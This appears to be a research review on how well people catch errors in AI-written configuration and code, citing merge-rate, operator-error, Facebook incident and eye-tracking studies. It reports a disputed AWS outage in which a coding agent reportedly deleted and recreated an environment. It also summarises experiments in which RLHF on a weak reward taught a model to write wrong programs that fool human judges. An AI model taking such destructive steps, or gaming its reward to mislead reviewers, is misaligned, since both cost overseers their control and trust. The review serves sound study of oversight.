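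Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within a given repository maintainers merge their changes less often than people's. The overall rate is high because developers use undisclosed agents mainly in projects that merge most of what they receive. Maintainers merged 86.2 percent of human-written pull requests in repositories with undisclosed-agent changes, compared with 75.6 percent elsewhere. When Barrak and colleagues capped the number of pull requests from very active repositories, the gap between agents' and people's merge rates within a repository shrank to 2.1 points for undisclosed agents and 8.4 for disclosed ones.

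In the size column, the median agent pull request is about four times as long as the median human one, so a reviewer who spends the same time on both spends about a quarter as much time per line on the agent's.

Barrak and colleagues also had a language model label what each change did, and corrected the totals with a human audit. They estimated that 14.2 percent of pull requests from undisclosed agents broadened permissions, compared with 9.8 percent from people and 9.5 percent from disclosed agents. These estimates are uncertain enough that the differences may not be real. The engineer may also have asked for the broader permissions. Maintainers merged permission-broadening changes from undisclosed agents about as often as those from people in the same repository.

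The study comes closest to comparing quality when it counts "sustainability smells", which are signs of possible waste such as oversized machines or logs that nobody deletes. Barrak and colleagues paired 2,645 agent changes to AWS configuration with human changes from the same repository and period. At least one new smell appeared in 10.4 percent of the agent changes and 10.3 percent of the human ones. Among pairs where both changes merged, the rates were 8.9 and 8.8 percent. The most common smell was a failure to keep Terraform's record of existing resources in shared storage.

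This is useful evidence that agents are no more wasteful than people in these six respects. We can learn little from it about intent errors, because the detector reads only the files and can't compare them with the request. A smell may not be a mistake, since the code or the project's documents gave a reason for the choice in a quarter of the confirmed cases.

### Why a merge rate is not a detection rate

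Suppose a change merges if the reviewer approves it and does not merge if the reviewer flags it. The merge rate is then p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f), the denominator of the earlier formula for wrong approvals, and it depends on three unknowns, p, h and f. Suppose also that two reviewers each receive 1,000 changes, 100 of them wrong. The first flags 92 percent of the wrong changes and 12 percent of the correct ones. The second reads nothing and flags 20 percent at random. Both have a merge rate of 80 percent, but the first approves 8 wrong changes and the second approves 80 on average.

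| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Merge rate | Wrong among merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 92 of 100 | 108 of 900 | 80% | 1% |
| Random | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% | 10% |

Both merge 800 changes, but the random reviewer lets through ten times as many errors.

Real merge rates are even harder to interpret, because pull requests close for many reasons unrelated to faults. Barrak and colleagues read 60 unmerged agent pull requests for the kinds of change that were accepted least often. No reason was recorded for 27, and another pull request had taken over the work of 12. Only six were closed after objections to the approach or failing checks. Of ten version upgrades by undisclosed agents, automation had closed four as stale, and newer upgrades had replaced three.

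Merge statistics also don't distinguish a pull request that was corrected after a reviewer caught a fault from one that was right from the start. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in early 2025, mostly outside infrastructure. Of these, 83.8 percent were merged, compared with 91.0 percent of the same developers' other pull requests. But 45.1 percent of the merged agent changes were revised first, most often to fix bugs, which a reviewer or someone else may have noticed.

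For the same reason, the lower merge rate of disclosed agents could have several causes. Maintainers may examine a change more closely when they see an agent's name on it, whatever they say about trusting AI code. Disclosed agents may also submit worse changes, perhaps because no developer checks them first. The first explanation would mean a higher h and the second a higher p, and the merge data are consistent with both.

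*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, January 2026) also measures whether the changes run. It uses an earlier version of the AIDev collection to compare agent pull requests that changed pipeline files with those that did not. Maintainers merged 67.8 percent of the pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8 percent of the others. They merged Copilot's pipeline changes more often than its other work (58.7 against 40.9 percent), but merged those from OpenAI's Codex less often than its other work (77.0 against 82.9 percent).

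Ghaleb then examined 99,930 pipeline runs and found that 75.6 percent succeeded when the pull request changed the pipeline, compared with 74.9 percent otherwise. He concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The evidence is weaker for intent errors, because a successful run shows that the pipeline finished, which is closer to validation than to a semantic check. A run can still succeed if an agent deploys to the wrong environment or removes a test, and removing a test makes success more likely. The study also has no human-written changes for comparison.

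### A disputed outage at Amazon

None of these studies followed the changes into production. Public accounts of outages caused by AI-made infrastructure changes are rare, and the best known is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of AWS went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire adds that the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, and that a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

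Amazon confirmed the outage but rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The company also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

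The two accounts can both be true, because an agent can make a destructive change that a badly configured role allowed. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which implies that an engineer could previously get that access without a colleague's approval. The incident can't show how often this happens, or whether a reviewer would have stopped the change.

A second dispute followed in March, about Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) wrote that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. Amazon replied that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to systems that let the engineering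 team's mistake spread too far. Even on Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error, one of the two kinds of error that automation bias covers.

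## How well people find errors in configuration

Most of the evidence on how well people find configuration errors is indirect. It comes from researchers who watched operators make mistakes, and from companies that counted the errors that got past review. To measure detection directly, researchers would give engineers Terraform files, firewall rules or access policies containing deliberately added errors and count how many the engineers flag.

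One experiment did plant a configuration error, but it tested repair rather than review. In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) built a small auction site with two Apache web servers, five Tomcat application servers and a database. In one task, they altered a configuration file so that a web server would fail when it restarted, and then crashed that server. Eight operators tried to repair it. Only two understood what was wrong and fixed it, after about an hour and a quarter.

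Two out of eight is an imprecise estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 65 percent. The operators' task also differed from review. They knew something was wrong because the site was handling half its usual traffic, but the fault could have been anywhere in the system. A reviewer has only a few lines to read but no symptom to indicate that they contain an error.

Some of the operators trusted the system's own messages too readily. When they saw a suggestion in a log to raise a limit on the number of clients, they raised it without working out whether the limit was the problem. This resembles a commission error, though the suggestion came from a log file, not an AI system.

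### Mistakes that operators did not notice

The repair task was one of several. The study had 21 volunteers: 14 graduate students, two operations staff and five professional programmers. They had a diagram of the system, written instructions and a live display of the site's traffic. In 43 runs they made 42 mistakes, including 24 misconfigurations and 14 incorrect restarts. Experts made many of the mistakes, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks.

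Fourteen people attempted the task of adding an application server, and only two finished without a mistake. Three novices described the new server correctly in Apache's configuration but forgot to add its name to a list on the last line. In simplified form, with invented names, the faulty file looked like this:

```
worker.app6.host=10.0.0.16
worker.app6.port=8009
worker.list=app1,app2,app3,app4,app5
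```

The last line should also contain `app6`. Without it, the new server runs but never receives a request. As with the disk repair that left out encryption, every line in the file looks reasonable, but something is missing.

Whether operators noticed a mistake depended heavily on what it did to the site:

| Mistake | Effect | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| New server missing from the list (three novices) | No visible change | Checked no logs, or the wrong ones |
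| Same server name listed twice (an expert and a novice) | Traffic handled fell by 50 to 90% | Gave up after 20 minutes on average |
| Application's database account lacked permissions (an expert and a novice) | Site unavailable | The expert fixed it in 45 minutes; the novice did not look for the cause |
| Database installed on the slower disk (one novice) | Lower maximum traffic | Never noticed |

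These operators were checking their own work, so the results don't show how often a second reader would find the errors. A colleague might spot the missing name because the file is new to them, or might assume that whoever added the server had tested it. But the operators who missed it had just read instructions for the task, which is more context than many reviewers have.

Validation caught only errors in the form of the file. During an upgrade to a newer version of Apache, its syntax checker caught three uses of settings that the new version no longer accepted. The checker accepted a file that lacked the rule for passing requests to the application servers. It also accepted files in which three operators, two of them experts, had pointed the new version at the old version's web pages, which works only until somebody deletes the old version.

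### Testing a change with copies of live requests

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a check for such mistakes, which they call validation. It is a semantic check because it tests what a component does. The operator works on the component in an isolated part of the live system. Software sends the component copies of real requests, recorded or live, and compares its replies with those of a component known to work. If the replies match for long enough, the operator moves the component into service.

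To test the method, they replayed 40 of the 42 mistakes:

| Kind of mistake | Number | Caught by testing one component | Caught when pairs were also tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| Latent (no effect until something else changes) | 11 | 0 | 4 |

In the four latent mistakes, operators had not configured the web servers to use a new application server. Each component worked on its own, so only testing them together could reveal the fault. Nagaraja and colleagues judged that the method would also have caught the two mistakes they could not replay, which would bring the total caught to 28 of 42, or two thirds. Some of the remaining 14 were unnecessary restarts or hardware replacements, so the figure is not a detection rate for configuration errors alone.

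Ordinary testing in a separate environment would have caught an estimated 17 of the 42 mistakes. It does worse partly because operators have to change some settings again when they move a component into the live system, and can make new mistakes then.

In eight further runs, operators used the check themselves, and it caught six of their nine mistakes. One operator had started the new web server with its default configuration. The check stopped the server from going live but did not give him enough information to fix the configuration, and he gave up after trying for 35 minutes.

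The method also needs a correct example for comparison. If a change is meant to alter a component's behaviour, different replies may be what the engineer wanted. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest looking for missing content or an unexpected structure in such cases, which is a weaker test. A new service that an AI system has configured from scratch may have no working counterpart.

### Errors that got past review at Facebook

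Facebook's records concern changes that had already gone through several safeguards. Tang and colleagues (2015) report in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* that engineers changed the company's configuration thousands of times a day. Programs called validators first tested each change against rules written by developers. Another engineer then reviewed the change as strictly as program code. Changes that affected the website also went through automated tests in a sandbox, a small separate copy of the system. Finally, a tool applied each change to a few live servers before the rest.

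Configuration errors still reached production. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* that configuration changes caused 16 percent of Facebook's service-level incidents. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) report that more than half of the misconfigurations behind high-impact incidents in a three-month period were subtle and used valid settings.

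Sun and colleagues analysed hundreds of configuration failures and say that trivial mistakes such as typos rarely cause them, which they credit to review and validation. Facebook's safeguards look less effective, judging by its figures. If more than half of the errors were subtle, a substantial minority may have been easier to find, and those got through too.

Neither account gives a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers stopped. Two invented teams show how little the mix of incidents reveals. Each makes 100 errors:

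| | Obvious errors | Share caught | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors left | Subtle share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 90% | 20 | 40% | 20 | 60% |
| Team B | 40 | 50% | 60 | 50% | 50 | 60% |

Team A's reviewers are excellent at finding obvious errors but poor at finding subtle ones, while Team B's are equally mediocre at both. An analyst who saw only the resulting incidents would get the same figure, 60 percent, for both teams.

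Individual cases are better evidence of why reviewers miss errors when they read a change. Sun and colleagues describe a one-line change to HBase, a database system, that raised a setting called the handler factor from 0.1 to 2. The value should be between 0 and 1, but that version of HBase did not enforce the limit, and the change slowed the system down. A reviewer who knew the range or looked it up could have caught the error.

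In a harder case, an engineer switched on an authorisation setting in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. The change looked like a security improvement and the new value was valid, but it activated code with an unknown bug, which later made a particular operation fail. To predict the failure from the diff, a reviewer would have had to find the bug in Hadoop's own code.

Shorter changes would not have helped with either case. About half of the Facebook configuration changes that Sun and colleagues cite revise only two lines. They recommend running a program's existing tests with the proposed settings in place of the usual ones. These adapted tests caught 62 of 64 real configuration failures, including cases where the fault was in the program. Reviewers could therefore have found these errors before deployment, but only by running the code.

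Rahman, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *Bugs in Infrastructure as Code*, classified defects in scripts for Puppet, a tool that configures machines. The largest class was "assignment", which covers faults that an engineer can fix by changing a few lines. The guidelines that accompany the classification recommend more code inspection and unit testing for this class. But a fault that takes only a few lines to fix is not necessarily easy to find. Correcting the HBase setting takes one line, and so does adding the missing server name to Apache's list.

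### What staged rollout adds

The last of Facebook's safeguards was a canary test, which applies a change to a small part of the live system and checks for harm. In Tang and colleagues' example, the first phase covered 20 servers and the second a full cluster of several thousand. An engineer specified which measurements to compare, such as how often users clicked on links, and how far each could fall. The tool reversed the change if the test failed. The procedure took about ten minutes.

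Canaries complement the earlier stages because they use real traffic. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people testing by hand overlook errors or take shortcuts under time pressure, and that a sandbox can miss errors because it is smaller than the real system. In one incident summarised by Continuous Delivery 2.0, in *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a canary halted a change that had made logs overflow. In another, an engineer ignored a canary's rejection of a change, which then caused crashes through a bug that depended on the timing of events.

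A change can also pass a canary and still cause an outage. Hu and colleagues describe an engineer who set a tracing rate, which controls how many requests a system records in detail, to 1.0. He believed this would trace every request from internal users, as before. Because of a subtlety in the code, it traced every request from all users, which overloaded the web servers and databases and took the service down. The change had been through a canary on a small cluster, where a slight increase in logging traffic to a database seemed unimportant.

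A small test can miss a setting that overloads a shared resource. Suppose each server with the new setting uses an extra 0.1 percent of a database's capacity. Twenty servers add 2 percent, which looks harmless, but a thousand add 100 percent. A second, larger phase would expose the problem if somebody measured the database as well as the servers under test.

According to a 2016 commentary on the Facebook paper, a short canary may miss damage to other applications and faults that build up slowly, such as memory leaks. Many intent errors in cloud configuration, such as an overly broad permission or a missing backup schedule, have no early symptom for a canary to detect. An engineer also cannot easily try a change on 20 servers first if it alters an access policy or network that all the servers share.

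Staged rollout remains central to Meta's approach, however. In *Trust But Canary* (2026), Meta's configuration engineers discuss canaries, gradual rollout and health checks. The introduction says that faster development with AI increases the need for safeguards.

### Seeded errors in spreadsheets and ordinary code

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because a wrong formula, like a wrong setting, can be valid and look sensible. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent.

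Groups did better, but not by as much as three independent inspectors should. If each person had a 63 percent chance of finding any given error, and one person's success had no bearing on another's, the chance that at least one of the three would find it would be:

1 − (1 − 0.63)³ = 0.95

The difference between 95 and 83 percent suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, or that groups fail to use everything their members find. Either would make adding a second or third approver to an infrastructure change less useful.

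Two differences suggest that Panko's 63 percent is optimistic for someone reviewing configuration alone. A spreadsheet shows its results beside its formulas, so an inspector can recalculate a total and see that it is wrong, but Terraform's plan doesn't show whether customers could still reach the service. Finding errors was also the students' whole task, whereas a reviewer at work may expect the change to be correct. However, professional engineers may be better at reviewing configuration than students are at inspecting spreadsheets.

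Experiments on ordinary code review provide the baseline for how well people detect errors in AI-written programs. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input safely, a well-known kind of security flaw. Reviewers detected the flaw more easily when they saw a version in which a possible attack was visible in the code.

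Braz and colleagues then warned those who had missed the flaw, and many found it on a second look. Sixty people still did not, so the detection rate was 59 percent even with a warning, and lower without one. The missing input check is like the missing encryption block because in both cases the reviewer has to notice that a protection nobody mentioned is absent. But Braz and colleagues' participants could see how the program used its input, whereas a reviewer of configuration often has to find out from another system what a setting will do.

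## An experiment on people judging wrong AI-written programs

Unlike faults that a researcher plants in a spreadsheet, errors in AI-written work can depend on how reviewers search for them, because developers train many models partly on people's approval. If reviewers can't see a certain kind of error, this training doesn't discourage it and may favour it over errors they do see.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge AI-written programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and training then adjusts the model to get higher ratings. Their model was small even for 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current AI systems, but the experiment is still useful for its findings about the human judges.

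### Ten judges and two versions of a model

The programs were answers to puzzles from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle. The starting model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained on correct solutions to such puzzles.

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they used a substitute reward. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the model was rewarded whenever its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests, the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less strongly with human verdicts (0.49).

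The judges were students with Python experience, mostly in computer science and electronic engineering. The researchers hired 20 and kept 10 after a practice round, dropping those who cheated or were very careless. Judges had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and they never saw the same puzzle twice.

Judges gave their confidence that the program was correct, and anything above 50 percent counted as acceptance. A correct verdict earned $9 if the judge was certain and $4 at 75 percent confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A judge with no idea would earn more on average by guessing with full confidence ($5) than by answering "unsure", so the confidence ratings are unreliable. But judges earned the same for accepting a correct program as for rejecting a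 wrong one, so the payments gave them no reason to favour acceptance.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The detection rate fell from 70.4 to 52.1 percent. The second row covers only puzzles that both versions got wrong, so the trained model can't look worse merely because it failed on different puzzles. Judges' overall approval rate also rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct.

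A wrong verdict is either a wrong program accepted or a correct program rejected (a false alarm). Wrong verdicts rose by 14.4 points and approvals by 14.3 points. If the share of correct programs had stayed exactly the same, these nearly equal rises would mean that almost all the extra mistakes were wrong programs accepted, and that the judges rejected about as many correct programs as before.

To estimate how much the judges' review helped, we need to know what share of the programs were correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll measured 35 percent for the starting model in their critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On that basis, the judges rejected about a third of the correct programs. With no review, 65 percent of programs would be wrong. Among the programs that judges approved, about 46 percent were wrong before training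 and nearly 60 percent after it, so most of the benefit of review was lost.

### Why the wrong programs looked right

One of the puzzles concerns a cinema queue. Each person holds a single 25, 50 or 100 ruble note, a ticket costs 25 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program has to work out whether the clerk can give everyone change. Here is an invented wrong answer:

```
def can_serve(notes):
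    small = 0              # 25-ruble notes in the till
    for note in notes:
        if note == 25:
            small += 1
        elif note == 50:
            small -= 1
        else:
            small -= 3
        if small < 0:
            return "NO"
    return "YES"
```

The function gives the correct answer for the queues 25, 25, 50, 50 (yes) and 25, 100 (no). A judge who tries only those two will accept the function. But it handles every 100 as if the clerk had to give three 25s in change, when a 50 and a 25 would also work. For the queue 25, 25, 50, 100 it returns "NO", although the clerk can serve everyone.

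Training on the two simplest tests rewards this program as highly as a correct one. It also rewards a program that fails on most inputs as highly as one that fails only on difficult inputs, if both pass those two tests. The model can therefore learn to write misleading programs without intending to mislead anyone. In one pair of wrong answers to the same puzzle, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3 percent. Yet the trained model's program passed every test that the judge wrote, while the starting model's failed the first.

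The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the errors that people look for. Judges often began by searching for code that might fail on unusual inputs. In the starting model's answer to the cinema puzzle, they noticed a line that checked the two previous notes even when there were none. The trained model's answer had no such line. The judge wrote five tests and accepted the program after it passed them all.

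The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. Judges who could not follow the logic relied more on tests, and the model had learned to write programs that passed them. The judges put in at least as much effort as before, spending 558 seconds on the average program, compared with 540, and writing slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version on all the tests for each puzzle instead of the two simplest. Its programs became more correct, and judges' rate of accepting wrong ones rose much less. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than further training itself, caused most of the damage.

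### How much the experiment can support

Ten judges are enough to suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. Nine of the ten made more mistakes after training, but the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). With a p-value that close to 0.05, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about twice the measured increase.

The ten-minute limit probably raised both error rates, since judges used most of the time they had. With an hour each, they might have tested more difficult inputs and closed some of the gap. But a colleague may well spend less than ten minutes reviewing a routine pull request, so the limit may be realistic.

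The size of the model matters more. A 7-billion-parameter model could not solve most of these puzzles, so passing two easy tests was a much easier way to earn the reward than writing a correct program. A stronger model would often write a correct program, so the effect on the total number of wrong approvals should be smaller. The remaining errors would still tend to be ones that simple tests miss.

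The reward also imitated hurried checking by design. This makes the experiment a good test of what happens when training and reviewers miss the same errors, but a poor guide to how often they do. Training on thorough tests, or on ratings from experts with plenty of time, would give the model a different incentive.

Chandna and colleagues also point out that the software cut off the text of about 30 to 35 percent of the programming puzzles before it reached the model, and limited answers to 384 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). The limit alone may have led the model to write denser code, which could explain part of the loss of readability.

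Chandna and colleagues draw their main evidence from a second experiment in the same paper, in which models answered questions about long stories. The stories were cut so short that more than 85 percent of them lacked the information needed to answer. When they used a newer model and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent instead of only making the answers more persuasive. They did not repeat the programming experiment or use human judges. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the programming effect. The original researchers reply there that such cuts are common in popular training software.

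The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading programs. It casts much less doubt on the measurements of people, who still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs they were shown. Judges were also misled much less often by the version trained on all the tests, which is evidence against the cuts being the main cause if the same limits applied to that version.

### Later measurements of unaided judgment

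Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people find faults without AI help. Neither repeats the comparison before and after training, but both have more participants.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right, assuming the function was correct. Participants recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the wrong ones.

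The hardest case concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. With simpler names, the wrong assertion was:

```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
    if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`. The assertion keeps duplicates from the first list, so it compares this result with `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10 percent of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92 percent recognised the correct assertion for the same function as correct.

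The detection rate was 49 percent and the false alarm rate was 26 percent. If 5 percent of changes were wrong and reviewers performed at these rates, 3.5 percent of the changes they approved would still be wrong. The actual share may be higher, because half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to recognise that one was wrong. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion did not help overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did. The assertions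 came from models that were already old in 2026, so newer models may make fewer or different mistakes.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, examined whether it matters who produced the code. Each of 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The experimenters then planted four faults in each method a participant had written and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. An AI model had written the ready-made solution in two cases out of three. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without other resources.

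| Code | Faults found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The last row corresponds to a colleague reviewing a pull request, and the middle row is closer to the engineer who prompted an AI system. The engineer's own check therefore has some value that an outside review can't fully replace. But ten participants said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially before first submitting it, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

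All three detection rates are probably too high for ordinary review. Participants knew the code contained faults, and there were at least four in a single method. The faults were also mechanical changes, such as swapping a plus for a minus, made after the code had passed its tests, rather than errors an AI model had made while trying to produce something plausible.

Missing protections seem to be harder to notice, even for the people who wrote the code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote code for encrypted connections and for login permissions, some with GitHub's assistant Copilot. None of the programs was fully secure. On the encryption task, only three people without Copilot and one with it acknowledged that their solution was insecure. On the login task, five without Copilot and two with it did. The difference between the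 groups was not statistically significant, so this is better evidence of a general weakness in recognizing insecure code than of harm from AI assistance.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals without programming experience to find flaws in eight AI-written data analyses, explained in plain language. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best participants earned a bonus. Some of the flaws that nobody found could have led to a bad decision. Participants caught incorrect statements more often than omissions. In a second survey, breaking the explanation into steps helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw, an analysis meant to cover a range of prices that tested only one. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first study.

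Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, gave 917 programming students AI-written code with deliberately added bugs. Students often fixed the bugs by editing the code directly, but hidden tests had already revealed that the code was wrong. Their success is therefore evidence that they could repair code they knew was faulty, but not that they would have noticed the bugs unaided.

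Records of everyday use, by contrast, show how people review AI suggestions but not how many wrong ones they accept. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters reported reading every line. These developers were careful, but nobody counted how many of the suggestions they accepted were wrong.

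The experiments with assertions and Java methods used only short pieces of code, so they also didn't measure how quickly detection falls as a change grows to several hundred lines. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposed asking programmers to find errors in blocks of code of varying length and complexity.

### From programs to configuration

The judges in the 2024 experiment could run the program as well as read it, but a reviewer of configuration can usually only read. The later experiments, in which people mostly had to reason from the text, are therefore closer to reviewing a Terraform file, and their detection rates of 49 and 67 percent are a more relevant starting point than the 70 percent for the untrained model's programs. Assertions also resemble configuration in form, since both state what should be true without listing the steps to get there. But readers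 of the assertions had a precise description of the function, and the request behind a configuration change is often vaguer.

The signs of trouble in these programs won't carry over to configuration, which rarely has loops that run past the end of a list. A short, tidy Terraform file can be as wrong as a tangled one. The experiments also don't show that current models have learned to write misleading configuration.

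The mechanism could still apply to configuration, with validation or a scanner in place of the simple tests. Configuration rarely comes with tests of its behaviour, so a developer who trains a model to write it may have to reward files that pass validation or that a judge, possibly another AI system, approves. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on an AI judge's approval with one trained on tests that ran its code. The judges in the evaluation read the answers without running them, whereas running the code clearly distinguished the models. Most configuration can't be run as easily.

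Selection can have a similar effect without any training. If a coding agent revises a file until every automated check passes, any errors left for the reviewer are ones those checks don't detect. This happened with Zhang and colleagues' CloudFormation templates. Most could be deployed after repeated attempts, but only a quarter met the expert's requirements.

When engineers do run a quick test of configuration, it usually establishes that something works. Suppose the request was to let only the application servers, whose addresses are in the range `10.0.4.0/24`, connect to a database. An AI system writes this rule (an invented example):

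```
ingress {
  from_port   = 5432
  to_port     = 5432
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["10.0.0.0/16"]
}
```

The application connects, so the obvious test passes. But the rule admits every machine in a range 256 times as large. To find the error by testing, the engineer would have to try to connect from a machine that should be refused.

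## An eye-tracking experiment on code labelled as AI-written

If automation bias affects code review, people will check a change less carefully when they believe an AI wrote it. Comparing real AI-written changes with human-written ones can't isolate the effect of this belief, because the changes also differ in size and in the faults they contain. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) therefore used only human-written code, falsely labelled parts of it as AI-written, and recorded where reviewers looked.

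The 32 participants worked in 20 software organisations and had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file. The code came from two popular open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

In two of the four files, one or two passages had a coloured highlight and a header giving a time, a prompt and the name of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. The researchers asked participants to imagine a company that let its staff use this tool if they labelled the result. An unlabelled passage would therefore have looked like a colleague's own work.

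### The crossover design and the planted faults

In a crossover design, every participant experiences both conditions. Here, half the participants saw labels in one pair of files and half saw them in the other pair:

| Participants | Storage file | Sessions file | Temperature file | Utilities file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Labelled | Labelled | Unlabelled | Unlabelled |
| 16 | Unlabelled | Unlabelled | Labelled | Labelled |

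Sixteen people read each passage with the label and 16 read it without. Because everyone reviewed both labelled and unlabelled files, a slow reader added time to both conditions. Each participant also reviewed the files in one of eight orders, which kept practice and tiredness from favouring one condition.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file. These were valid Python that did the wrong thing, for example by using the wrong variable or calling the wrong function. One file contained a fault like this, shown here in simplified form with invented names:

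```
merged = defaults.copy() if defaults is not None else None
merged.update(extra)
```

If there are no defaults, `merged` is `None` and the second line crashes. The code still passes a syntax check, as does configuration with an intent error.

Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults. They planted the faults only to make the review realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment therefore gives no detection rate for either condition, and its finding that people looked longer at code labelled as AI-written doesn't show that they found more faults in it.

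### Longer looks at complex code

An eye tracker records fixations and saccades. A fixation occurs when the eye rests on one spot, for more than 200 milliseconds in this experiment. The total fixation time in a passage indicates how long the reader spent processing it. A saccade is the quick jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest that someone is reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming.

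The label increased fixation time. Its estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.09 to 0.56. Leaving aside differences between passages, this multiplies the expected time by:

e^0.33 = 1.39

That is 39 percent more time, with an interval from 9 to 75 percent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

The increase was larger for code that took longer to read. On six lines with nested conditions, which took about 15 seconds to read, participants spent an extra 5 seconds when they saw the label. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60 percent more. The label made almost no difference on passages that were quick to read. Some participants said they assume a colleague had a reason for writing complicated code, but suspect that complexity in AI-written code is unnecessary.

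A typical Terraform block is short, flat and similar to the blocks around it. If the pattern carries over to configuration, an AI label would draw little extra attention to code that looks simple, even if the setting is wrong. When an encryption block is missing, reviewers also have nothing to look at.

The label had no detectable effect on jump length. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which makes a change of much more than 10 percent unlikely. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly, although many said they had been more thorough. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, though, because someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length but has arguably checked more.

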